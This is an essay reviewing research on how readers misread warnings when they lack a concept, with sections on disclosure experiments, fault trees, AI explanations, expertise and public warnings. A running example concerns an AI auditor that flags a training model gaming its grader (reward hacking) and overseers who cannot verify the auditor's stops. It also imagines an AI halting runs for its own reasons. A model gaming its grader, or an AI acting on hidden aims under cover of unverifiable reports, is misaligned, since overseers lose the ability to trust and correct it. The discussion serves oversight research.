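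Customers can draw a conclusion from a missing rating only if they know that ratings exist. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, shows formally that information unravels when everyone is fully aware but may fail to when someone is not. Some senders profit from this. For example, the contractors in Francetich and Schipper's *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) don't tell a client that the work could cost less than she imagines.

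An AI's overseer could miss an omission in the same way. An audit might list several checks on the scoring script but none on the model's aims. An overseer who knows about grader-pleasing can ask why nobody checked for it, but the list looks complete to one who doesn't.

A true report can even do a sender more harm than silence. In another of Halpern and Piermont's examples, a restaurant has a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and a meal there is worth that amount to a customer. The customer thinks the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and so values a meal at an unknown restaurant at 1.75. A restaurant of quality 2, which is above average, displays its true rating. A customer who understands the scale values a meal there at 2. But a customer who assumes that the scale is pass or fail, with 1 and 2 both counting as a fail, thinks the quality is probably 1. That customer values the meal at 1.33, which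 is less than if the restaurant had displayed nothing.

In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested the theory about silence with students in the United States and China. Pairs of students played 15 rounds as sellers and buyers of a product that varied only in quality. Sellers could be vague about the quality but could not lie. In round 16 the product also had a feature that could raise or lower its value to the buyer. In one group both players heard about the feature at the start of the round, while in the other only the sellers did, and a buyer found out only if the seller's message mentioned it.

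For products with the worst combination of quality and feature, the theory predicted that sellers would keep unaware buyers unaware. Information did unravel less often with unaware buyers (36 of 132 outcomes) than with aware buyers (78 of 146).

However, the result did not arise for the reason the theory gives. Of the 66 sellers with unaware buyers, 46 mentioned the feature, although they would have gained by staying silent. Only 19 of the 66 buyers then bought the best quantity, compared with 45 of 71 in the other group, so at least 27 of the 46 buyers whose sellers mentioned the feature did not. Li and Schipper conclude that the news confused them. Buyers in the other group had also learned of the feature only that round, but before the seller's message arrived. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about silence, and better evidence that people can struggle to use a new alternative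 when they first learn of it from the message they have to interpret.

Awareness doesn't guarantee that people will read silence correctly either. In laboratory experiments, Jin (2015) found that people who knew what a sender could have disclosed were still not suspicious enough when the sender withheld it, unless they received repeated feedback. Their awareness at least made suspicion possible, since "skepticism presupposes awareness" (Li and Schipper).

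### Becoming aware can increase uncertainty

Learning a missing concept can make an overseer less certain of what is going on. In the training example, an overseer who doesn't yet know about grader-pleasing takes a warning to mean that there is definitely a bug, so their uncertainty is zero. After learning about it, they think there is an 80% chance of a bug and a 20% chance of grader-pleasing, and their uncertainty rises to 0.722 bits. Their beliefs have become more accurate, but a developer who judged explanations by how confident they left people would count this one as a failure.

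This calculation assumes that learning about a new fault doesn't change the overseer's odds of a bug versus no fault. Economists call this rule reverse Bayesianism. Francetich and Schipper apply it only to possibilities that a person can't rule out after considering why someone chose to raise the new one.

Halpern and Piermont think that the rule is often wrong for people who can reflect on their own unawareness, because discovering a gap can be evidence about other things. In their example, someone sees another person behave oddly and decides that the person is irrational. The observer then becomes aware of a fact they had missed. This reminds them that they didn't fully understand the situation, so they think it more likely that the other person had a good reason. An overseer who searched the script, found no bug and dismissed the AI as unreliable might reconsider in the same way, and change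 their mind about the AI as well as the run.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes revise even more than this. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, found that when the world itself might have changed, people eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. An AI that tells its overseer about a new kind of fault therefore can't assume that the overseer's other beliefs will stay the same.

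### Is it enough to say "stop"?

The missing alternative might not matter if the overseer trusts the AI. The AI could say "repair the script" when there is a bug and "stop the run" when the model is pleasing its grader. An overseer who obeyed would have a loss of 0.18 per run, the same as one who understood the reasons. People do follow warnings they don't understand, including the security warnings in their web browsers.

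The arithmetic is correct, and obeying the AI remains worthwhile even with a fair number of false alarms. Suppose the AI also says "stop" in one out of ten runs that have no fault. Necessary stops still occur in 2% of all runs, but unnecessary ones now occur in 9%, making up about four stops in five. The expected cost rises from 0.18 to 0.63 per run, which is still much less than the 2.10 for repairing the script every time. The AI would have to stop about 43% of fault-free runs before obeying it cost as much. When an undetected fault costs twenty times as much as halting, a plain instruction to stop is very valuable, and it would be foolish to withhold one until the overseer had learned the concept.

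The overseer has no good way to find out how many of the stops are false alarms. After each one, they would examine the script. If the problem was that the model was pleasing its grader, they would find nothing wrong with the script and record a false alarm. Even if the AI never made a mistake, its record would show every stop as a false alarm. An overseer who relied on this record would gradually stop obeying a perfect AI, while one who ignored it would go on obeying an AI that had become unreliable or that stopped runs for reasons of its own. Someone who had the concept could check the stops, but the overseer would then be relying on that person's judgement.

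"Stop" also does little to help an overseer decide what to do next. The example assumed that retraining cures the fault, but if the grader still rewards flattery, a retrained model may learn to flatter it again. If the fault came back in half of the retrained runs, each case would need two halts on average and would cost 10 instead of 5. The overseer would have to change what the grader rewards to prevent this, and an instruction to stop gives them no reason to examine the grader.

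An overseer who can't describe a property can get a little further with a label that serves as a proxy for it. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) describes a customer who wants one kind of quantum computer and not another, but doesn't know the property that distinguishes them, so she can't specify it in a contract. If she knows that a certain company's machines are all of the unwanted kind, though, she can demand the right to return the computer if that company made it.

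Similarly, an overseer could refuse to release any model that the auditing AI had labelled "grader-pleasing", without knowing what the label meant. Unlike an instruction to stop a single run, this rule would cover future runs, and the overseer could write it into a policy or a contract. But the overseer would still depend on the AI to apply the label correctly. If the AI began to label the wrong runs, the overseer could follow the rule exactly and still release the models it was meant to block.

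## Do readers and experts notice that an alternative is missing?

An overseer who suspects that their list of possible faults is incomplete can add a category for all other faults. This helps only if they give the category a realistic probability, and people usually set it much too low. Three psychologists showed this in 1978 by asking people why cars don't start.

### The car that will not start

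A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use them to estimate risks too new to have a track record, such as leaks from buried nuclear waste. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), gave college students a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh, "All Other Problems", was a catch-all for everything not listed. Some students received a tree without three of the named branches. Every student read instructions saying that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities, then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

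*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results. Students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to the catch-all, and 39.0% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to the catch-all, but they attributed only 14.0%. They assigned most of the difference to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

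| Who saw which tree | What the catch-all should have received | What it received | Share of the missing branches' probability that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since they moved 41% of the missing probability, compared with 16% for students, although the study included only 29 mechanics. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree, but still didn't allow fully for what was missing.

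In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. An audit report that omits a kind of fault could likewise make the listed faults seem more likely than they are and the training run seem safer than it is.

People also judged a cause to be more important when Fischhoff and colleagues split its branch of the tree into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. If an audit listed "errors in reading the answers" and "errors in adding up the scores" instead of "bugs in the scoring script", its reader might well think a bug more likely, even without new evidence of one.

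Most of the students presumably knew that an ignition system can fail but were not considering it, and mentioning it would have reminded them. An overseer who has never thought of grader-pleasing cannot be reminded of it, so the experiment probably understates how badly such an overseer would do.

Even so, a catch-all that is too small can be much better than none. The students in the first row of the table gave theirs about 30% of the probability it should have had. In the earlier example of the training run, a warning of a fault meant a 20% chance that a repair would leave a serious problem untreated. An overseer who underestimated this chance by the same proportion would put it at 6% and still halt the run, because halting was worthwhile above 4%. But if the loss from the untreated problem were 50 instead of 100, halting would be worthwhile only above 8%, and the same underestimate would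 lead them to repair the script and carry on.

Experts also leave branches out of their own analyses. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Experts also make too little allowance for being wrong. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

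### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the small catch-all:

- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the label "all other problems" brings few examples to mind.
- **Ambiguity.** People may file a cause from a missing branch under one that remains, for instance by counting an ignition fault as battery trouble.
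- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included all the main causes.

To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse where the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility accounted for none of the error, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree should look like.

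The students knew from the start that the list might be incomplete, but they still made the catch-all too small. A general warning that something might be missing could have corrected them if the cause had been trust in the list's author, but they needed examples of what was missing. Ambiguity also played a part in the training example, where the overseer took "the wrong reason" to mean the only kind of fault they knew.

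Another possible remedy is to ask readers to think of more causes themselves, but this can backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to produce more causes gave the catch-all a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. Two further experiments suggest that this happens mainly to people who know little about the subject, while those who know more go by the causes they recalled. An overseer who struggled to list ten other things that might be wrong with a training run could end up more confident that the script was to blame, so asking for two or three might be safer.

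### Readers of AI explanations fill the gaps themselves

A catch-all in a fault tree at least shows readers that something may be missing. Most explanations have no catch-all, and their readers may not realise that they have gone beyond what the explanation covers.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit, using six facts about each applicant. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw three common kinds of explanation for one applicant's score:

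- A feature-importance chart shows how much each fact raised or lowered the score.
- A counterfactual gives the smallest changes that would have led to a different outcome.
- A set of response curves shows how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewers asked which three facts had affected the score most, whether a given fact had raised or lowered it, what would happen to the score if that fact's value increased, and what the applicant could do to reach a score of 50. They told people to use only that explanation. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

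People mostly understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and instead made assumptions to reach one. All nine used the response curves to rank the facts by importance. One reasoned that the applicant's record of paying on time must have mattered most because it had the steepest curve. But a steep curve only means that changing the fact would change the score a lot, not that the fact contributed a lot to the present score. Seven people assumed that the facts changed in the counterfactual were the most important. Four assumed that the feature-importance chart also showed which way to change each fact.

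Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations". An explanation is leaky when it hides something about how it works that readers need to know to see what they can't conclude from it.

The interviewers then showed all three explanations side by side, which together contained everything needed to answer all four questions, but this didn't reliably correct people's mistakes. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive. They took any other explanation that seemed to agree with it as confirmation, and sometimes ignored one that conflicted. One person dismissed the feature-importance chart as making no sense and kept reading importance from the curves.

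A chatbot that chose the right explanation for each question did little better. One person read about feature importance but still believed that the facts in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot gave people the correct information but didn't tell them why their earlier conclusions were unfounded.

Nine interviews are few, and an interviewer who asks a question implies that it has an answer. The researchers' larger test, with 316 people online, dealt with this objection by offering the answer "cannot tell from this explanation". One group saw either a feature-importance chart or response curves, with a short note on what the explanation showed. A second group could also question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. The third group's chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, did the same and then supplied an explanation that could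 answer it. People in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell". The table gives the proportion of those six that people got right:

| Explanation | Explanation and note only | Chatbot states the limit | Chatbot states the limit and supplies another explanation |
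|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limit raised the score by 21 percentage points for the chart and 18 for the curves. Adding the other explanation raised it by a further 16 points for the chart and 26 for the curves.

People also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. If they had simply become warier and chosen "cannot tell" more often, they would have done worse on these. With the feature-importance chart, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6% to 79.2% with the simpler chatbot and 80.4% with the full one. With the response curves, the full chatbot raised it by 13 points.

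It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from time and attention, because people without a chatbot finished in about 10 minutes, while the other two groups took about 16. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two chatbots, whose users spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions. The online test also had no group whose chatbot gave the right explanation without stating the limit, so only the interviews provide evidence that the explanation alone is insufficient.

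For an overseer, the most useful finding may be that the two parts of the correction worked best together. This favours a warning that rules out the scoring bug and names the real fault. Even when given both parts, people in the online test missed more than a third of the limits, although they answered within minutes of talking to the chatbot.

### Experts and novices see different similarities

A sender who noticed the gap in a reader's knowledge could write the warning differently. Experts find such gaps hard to notice, partly because they not only know more about their subject than novices but also categorize it differently.

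In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) to sort 24 textbook physics problems by how they would solve them, without working them out on paper. The experts made 8.4 categories on average and the novices made 8.6. When asked to sort the problems again, both groups largely repeated their first sort.

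The two groups' categories had little in common. Novices grouped problems by the objects or words in them, such as "rotational things" or "blocks on inclined planes". Experts grouped them by the law of physics needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Of the 20 categories that more than one person in a group used, only five appeared in both groups. The experts also took longer over their first sort, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices, so quick recognition doesn't explain the difference.

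In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the set entirely by surface features, while a physics professor's categories matched the underlying laws for all but one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate grouped problems partly by law but separated, for example, force problems with springs from other force problems. Because the study describes individual sorters, it is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as a measurement of it.

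The novice had a category called "Conservation of Energy", which sounds like an expert's. It contained two problems that the researchers had worded in terms of energy but that required conservation of momentum. The novice knew the name of the law but could not tell when it applied. A teacher who heard the name could easily have overestimated how much the novice understood.

Novices and experts can have the same number of groups but divide items among them differently, which the earlier table of faults calls having different partitions. Suppose an auditing AI tells its overseer, "This is the same problem as last week." If the AI groups runs by what the model has learned to pursue, and the overseer groups them by which script produced the scores, they will take the sentence to refer to different problems. Neither will have any reason to ask, because the sentence makes sense to both.

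### The curse of knowledge

People who know something also tend to overestimate how much others know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. OpenSesame, which sells training courses, describes an experiment in which Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail. Experts underestimated the time, and those with more expertise underestimated it more.

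Economists have modelled the curse as a weighted average. When someone with extra information predicts what a person without it believes,

prediction = w × (informed belief) + (1 − w) × (uninformed belief)

If w is 0, the prediction is correct, and if w is 1, the informed person assumes that everyone knows what they know. In the training example, the auditing AI is certain that the model is pleasing its grader, while the overseer doesn't consider the possibility and so in effect gives it no chance. An auditing AI with w = 0.1 would expect the overseer to put the chance at 10%. Since the overseer should halt the run at anything above 4%, the AI would expect them to halt it and see no need to explain further. Even a mild curse could therefore make the AI wrong about what its overseer will do.

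In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) examined how the error grows as people learn. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. The 131 students went through the questions three times. The researchers compared the estimates with the scores of 100 other students, who had answered 44% of the questions correctly.

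| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the student answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Estimate of how many others would know the answer | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Students overestimated others' knowledge by 9 percentage points in the first round, when they had only just seen the answers, and by 12 in the third. They also became slightly worse at telling which questions others would find hard. This second error may be more serious for someone writing a warning, who needs to know which part of it to explain.

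The students relied on their own knowledge less with each round, but according to Tullis and Feder, their own experience had also stopped being informative. In the first round, a question that a student found difficult was probably difficult for others too. By the third round, the student could answer nearly all the questions and could no longer use their own experience to tell which ones were hard. When the researchers reduced students' reliance on their own knowledge in a later experiment, the estimates did not improve.

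This would explain why the curse of knowledge is hard to overcome. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies in which people remained biased even when they were explicitly warned about the bias, told to take the other person's perspective, or offered money for ignoring what they knew. None of these measures gives an expert information about what the other person knows.

The changes between rounds were small, and going through 40 facts three times falls far short of making someone an expert. A missing fact is also easier to supply than a missing concept. But because the same people made estimates before and after they learned, the experiment isolates the effect of learning, which more realistic comparisons of experts and novices can't do.

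### What experts learn from a conversation

Experts can do much better when the other person is able to reply. Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark showed this in 1987 with pairs of people who arranged pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city well and others didn't. The experts quickly realised when they were talking to a novice, and changed how they referred to the landmarks.

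In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words and six turns to identify a particular figure the first time. They needed 11 words and two turns by the third trial, and only four words by the sixth. Isaacs and Clark's pairs also became more efficient with practice.

Speakers manage this by checking that they have understood each other, which researchers call grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, give the example of a man who says "my dogs" to mean his feet. The conversation can go on only once his listener understands this. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, argue that speakers watch their listeners for signs of understanding and change what they are saying midway if necessary. They studied people directing others in building Lego models. A director who can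 see the builder's table can notice a misunderstanding that the builder may be unaware of, such as when the builder reaches for the wrong brick.

In the experiments by Hinds and by Tullis and Feder, people had to predict what absent strangers knew, without any replies that could correct them. Isaacs and Clark's experts couldn't see which picture their partner picked up, but they heard an immediate reply, and both partners had the same pictures to describe and ask about.

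The experts' task was also easier than the auditing AI's because the novices mostly lacked names. Someone who has never heard of the Chrysler Building can still see it in a photograph and find it from a description, so an expert who was unsure whether a partner knew a name could give the name and a description together. The auditing AI can't point to grader-pleasing in the same way, because an overseer who looks at the run sees only rising scores.

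An expert who can't watch the reader can instead receive information about what the reader knows. *Improving Instructional Explanations in Netbased Communication Between Experts and Laypersons* (Wittwer, 2005) describes a series of experiments, conducted with Matthias Nückles and Alexander Renkl, in which computer experts answered laypeople's written questions from a separate room. The laypeople first rated their own computer knowledge in a questionnaire. The researchers varied whether the experts saw the ratings and whether those ratings were correct. When experts saw correct ratings, laypeople learned more from the answers and needed to ask fewer follow-up questions. In one experiment, with 80 pairs, the ratings led experts to adapt their answers to each person rather than simplify them for everyone.

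Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2008) found that people learned as little from an adviser who underestimated their knowledge as from one who overestimated it. An auditing AI that wrote every warning for a complete beginner could therefore also fail to inform its overseer.

On a questionnaire of this kind, people can report that they know little about computers, but they can't report that they lack a concept they have never thought of. An overseer who believed that every wrong reason was a scoring bug might honestly claim to be an expert on wrong reasons.

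Letting the reader reply is not enough either. *Diagnosis and repair?*, by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, cites earlier research showing that online advisers generally don't notice where a layperson's understanding is wrong. When they do, they often just give the correct information without explaining what was wrong with the layperson's view. Xuan and colleagues' first chatbot also left out this explanation, and their interviews suggest why it matters.

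A reply shows whether the reader understood a warning only if a reader who misunderstood it would have replied differently. If the overseer answers "Thanks, I'll fix it", the auditing AI can't tell, because the overseer could write that either way. It can learn more by seeing which files the overseer then changes, much as someone instructing a Lego builder can by watching the builder's table. An overseer who edits the scoring script but not the grader's criteria has shown how they interpreted the warning.

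### Would a language model judge its reader better?

The Explanation Navigator shows that a language model can be part of a system that catches readers' mistakes. The model infers from a reader's question what they want to learn, then checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. But Xuan and colleagues gave the model a prepared list of what each explanation could not show, including the misreadings from their interviews, rather than rely on it to work out these limits itself. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model could discover a gap nobody had found before.

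Tullis and Feder's account of the curse of knowledge gives a reason to doubt that a model can tell which questions people find hard. If it answers easy and hard questions equally well, it can't use its own success to judge how hard they are for people, just as the students couldn't by the third round. But a model has also read a great deal of beginners' writing, including their questions and mistakes, and could learn from that where they go wrong.

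The design of the trivia experiment could be used to test this. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of overseers would draw the right conclusion from each of a set of warnings, then compare its estimates with the actual percentages. They should score the average error separately from how well the model ranks the warnings. If the model overestimated every percentage by the same amount, researchers could correct it by subtracting that amount. But if it couldn't tell which warnings overseers would misread, it would need information about the particular overseer.

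## What do studies of public warnings show?

For decades, researchers have tested warnings written for the public, such as medicine labels, browser alerts and storm bulletins. They show a warning to people who lack the writer's knowledge and ask what it means, and some also record what those people do next. They distinguish understanding a warning (comprehension) from doing what it advises (adherence), since people can do either without the other.

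### From noticing a warning to acting on it

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) models how a warning takes effect. A source sends the warning through a channel, such as a label or a loudspeaker. The recipient then has to notice it, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act before their behaviour changes.

Many failures stop this process at a recognisable stage. A driver may not see a sign, for example, or may see it and not believe it. A missing concept causes a failure at the comprehension stage, but the process often continues. The reader misunderstands the warning, believes the mistaken version, and acts on it.

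*Perceived Product Hazard Norms in Younger and Older Adults* (Bowles, 2004) gives two examples. One label instructs people to stay away from the back of a running boat. A passenger assumes the danger is the propeller and leans over the stern, clear of the blades but still in an area where exhaust can build up to lethal levels. Another label instructs people to wear gloves when using a high-powered paint sprayer. The jet can force poisonous paint through the skin, but a user who thinks the gloves are for keeping hands clean may not wear them.

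The passenger and the painter both made the same mistake as the overseer who took "the wrong reason" to mean a scoring bug, even though the passenger was trying to obey and the painter chose not to. An observer would probably overlook the painter's mistake, blame a lack of motivation, and recommend a bigger label in red.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, a good warning has four parts: a signal word such as "DANGER", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and instructions for avoiding it. They add that the writer can omit any part that the others make obvious. The labels on the boat and the sprayer contained only the instruction. Their writers may have thought the hazard was obvious, a kind of judgement that experts tend to get wrong.

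### Browser warnings and the blue button

The best evidence that people can obey a warning without understanding it comes from Google's Chrome browser. When someone visits a secure website, the browser encrypts the data and checks the site's identity. If the check fails, the browser halts the connection and shows a warning, and the user decides whether to continue. The check may have failed because someone on the network is impersonating the site to read what the user sends, or only because of a badly configured server or a Wi-Fi log-in screen.

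Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, wanted users to understand where the attacker might be, which data was at risk, and how likely a false alarm was. Earlier studies had found that people confused SSL warnings with virus alerts. One person told researchers, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen." This might be true of a virus, but an attacker on the network can intercept data from any computer.

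Chrome's old warning described a certificate from an issuer the computer's operating system did not trust. Felt and colleagues replaced this with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal information, such as passwords, from the site. The new text required a reading level between sixth and seventh grade, down from eleventh grade.

They tested the new text with one-question surveys that people answered to get into news sites and other websites, and collected 7,537 answers. Each person saw the new text, Chrome's old text or the text from one of three other browsers, all in the same plain layout. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. The choices were that the computer might get malware (harmful software such as a virus) or that a hacker might read the email, which was the right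 answer.

| Warning text | Readers who identified the right threat |
|---|---|
| New Chrome text | 49.2% |
| Firefox | 39.3% |
| Internet Explorer | 39.3% |
| Old Chrome text | 37.7% |
| Safari | 35.9% |

Readers of the four older texts did worse than the 50% that random guessing would have produced, so they were not merely guessing. Most of them had a definite but mistaken idea of the threat. The new text may have taught some readers the right answer, or it may only have stopped suggesting the wrong one. It is unclear which, because the survey had no "don't know" option.

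Felt and colleagues also asked what information a hacker might be able to see if the reader ignored a warning on Facebook's website or Bank of America's. The choices were friends' photos, films the reader had watched, bank statements, documents on the reader's computer, or all of these. With the new text, 75% chose "all" for Facebook and 65% for the bank. Only 12% chose photos for Facebook and 18% statements for the bank. The older texts did about as badly. They accept that "all" was a reasonable answer for Facebook, where people also post films, but not for a bank. Most readers realised that some information was at risk but couldn't tell which.

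The results about false alarms look better. Banks rarely misconfigure their websites, so a warning on a bank's site is more likely to signal a real attack. With all five texts, people thought a hacker was more likely to see their bank balance than their choice of films. Felt and colleagues take this as a sign that people can judge false alarms to some extent. But someone who knew nothing about false alarms might give the same answer, because thieves are more interested in bank accounts.

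Felt and colleagues then tested the warnings on users of pre-release versions of Chrome for a month in 2014. Besides changing the text, they made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site until users clicked "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design". Each row of the table covers more than 4,000 warnings.

| Text | Design | Warnings that users obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
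| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The button for ignoring the warning was also slightly larger with the new text, which might have cancelled out a small benefit. Adding the new design raised adherence by another 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

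The people who answered the survey were not the people who received the real warnings, so the figures can't show that any one person obeyed without understanding. But changing the wording affected comprehension and barely affected behaviour. The design change had a large effect on behaviour, even though it added no text about the threat. Chrome users decided on half of all such warnings within 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time for the wording to influence them.

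Felt and colleagues regard adherence as a second-best goal when comprehension fails. It is still worthwhile if ignoring a true warning does much more harm than obeying a false one, as in the earlier calculation for an overseer told only to stop. However, the researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the design may have made people obey false alarms just as often as true ones. Obeying one warning may also protect people only briefly. A user who thinks the threat is a virus could close the page, scan the computer, find nothing and then log in from another browser on the same network.

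### Typhoon Haiyan

It is still unclear whether people on the Philippine coast lacked a word or a concept when they heard about a "storm surge". A storm surge is a rise in sea level caused by a storm, mostly by its winds pushing water ashore. On November 7, 2013, the day before Typhoon Haiyan arrived, the national weather agency warned of surges of up to seven metres. The forecast was good. IRIDeS (2015), a Japanese disaster research institute, later measured surges of up to six metres near the shoreline in the city of Tacloban.

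Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 6,000 people. *Assessing early warning efforts for Typhoon Haiyan in Leyte* (Ocon and Neussner, 2015) compares death rates in places with equally strong winds. In Tacloban and two neighbouring towns on the coast, 180 of every 10,000 residents died, compared with nine of every 10,000 in inland areas that the storm surge did not reach.

Ocon and Neussner draw on interviews with 41 survivors, conducted for the German development agency GIZ. Many residents and political decision-makers admitted they had not been familiar with the term "storm surge". One man said people would have left if the authorities had called it a "tsunami" or a "tidal wave". This is plausible because news coverage of the 2004 and 2011 tsunamis had made people aware of what a tsunami can do. EARTH Magazine's *Super-typhoon Haiyan tests Philippines warning protocols* suggests that forecasters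 might use terms such as "tsunami-like storm surge", although these may not be scientifically accurate.

Researchers from IRIDeS surveyed 642 people in the same three places in March 2014, and about 70% had left their homes. Jibiki, Kure and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of early warning systems*, examined whether the unfamiliar term explained why others had stayed. They found that many people had underestimated the typhoon and those who had not were more likely to leave. But they could not conclude that misunderstanding the term had directly caused people to underestimate the typhoon or to stay. They thought the warnings were accurate but not "personalized", meaning that residents did not apply them to their own situation.

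This result doesn't prove that the term was harmless. The interviews and the survey reached only survivors, so they missed anyone who misunderstood the term, stayed at home and drowned. But the remark about tsunamis was one man's guess about what other people would have done. Ocon and Neussner's interviewees also gave reasons for staying that were unrelated to vocabulary, such as a fear of looting. Of the 29 people who answered a question about their homes, nine either didn't know they lived in a potential surge area or assumed they weren't in one. The official surge map would not necessarily have corrected them, because it showed a much smaller area than what flooded.

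People may have known the term and still not imagined water several metres deep, which would fit both sets of findings. Someone who had only seen storms push the sea a little way up the street would know the word "surge" and have a concept for it, but their contrast set would contain only surges that people survive. Calling it a "tsunami" might have made people think of something deadlier, but it might also have misled them. Most tsunamis follow earthquakes, so a resident who had felt no earthquake might have dismissed the warning.

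Some people who obeyed the warnings also died. Many evacuation centres were in the area that flooded, and several were single-storey buildings, typically schools, that could not withstand the waves. Ocon and Neussner call them "deathtraps". People who went to a centre because officials ordered them to were relying on the officials' map. A person who had pictured the height of the water could at least have asked whether the building had an upper floor.

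### Hard words and missing concepts on medicine labels

Medicine labels make it easier to tell whether readers lack a word or a concept, because researchers can change the wording and ask again. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviews 28 such studies. In several of them, Davis, Wolf, Webb and their colleagues showed people real labels and asked what the labels meant or how to take the medicine.

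| Instruction on the label | Who read it | Correct interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 251 clinic patients | 84% |
| Do not take dairy products, antacids or iron preparations within one hour of the medicine | The same 251 patients | 7.6% |
| The same instruction about dairy products, antacids and iron | 74 patients with a reading level of sixth grade or below | 0% |
| Take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m. | 395 adults | 90% |
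| Take two tablets by mouth twice daily | The same 395 adults | 83% |
| Take one teaspoonful by mouth three times daily | The same 395 adults | 73% |

Jeetu and Girish (2010) report in *Prescription Drug Labeling Medication Errors* that 46% of 395 adults misunderstood at least one of the five labels they saw. The proportion was 63% among people with limited literacy and still 38% among those who read well.

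Some of these mistakes come from hard words. Webb and colleagues recommended replacing "external" with "on your skin", and "prolonged or excessive exposure" to sunlight with "limit your time in the sun". When Wolf and colleagues tested plainer labels with 500 patients, the patients were significantly more likely to interpret them correctly. These readers already knew about skin and sunlight, so they needed only familiar words.

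Other labels use easy words and are still misunderstood. In a study of 691 first-generation immigrants to the Netherlands, fewer than a quarter correctly interpreted "Take with water, not with milk". The recommended correction is to tell people to avoid dairy products. The label's writer had that whole category in mind, but a reader who thinks only of milk could take the pill with water and then eat yogurt. Some errors may have come from reading a second language, so the study doesn't show how many people lacked the category of dairy products.

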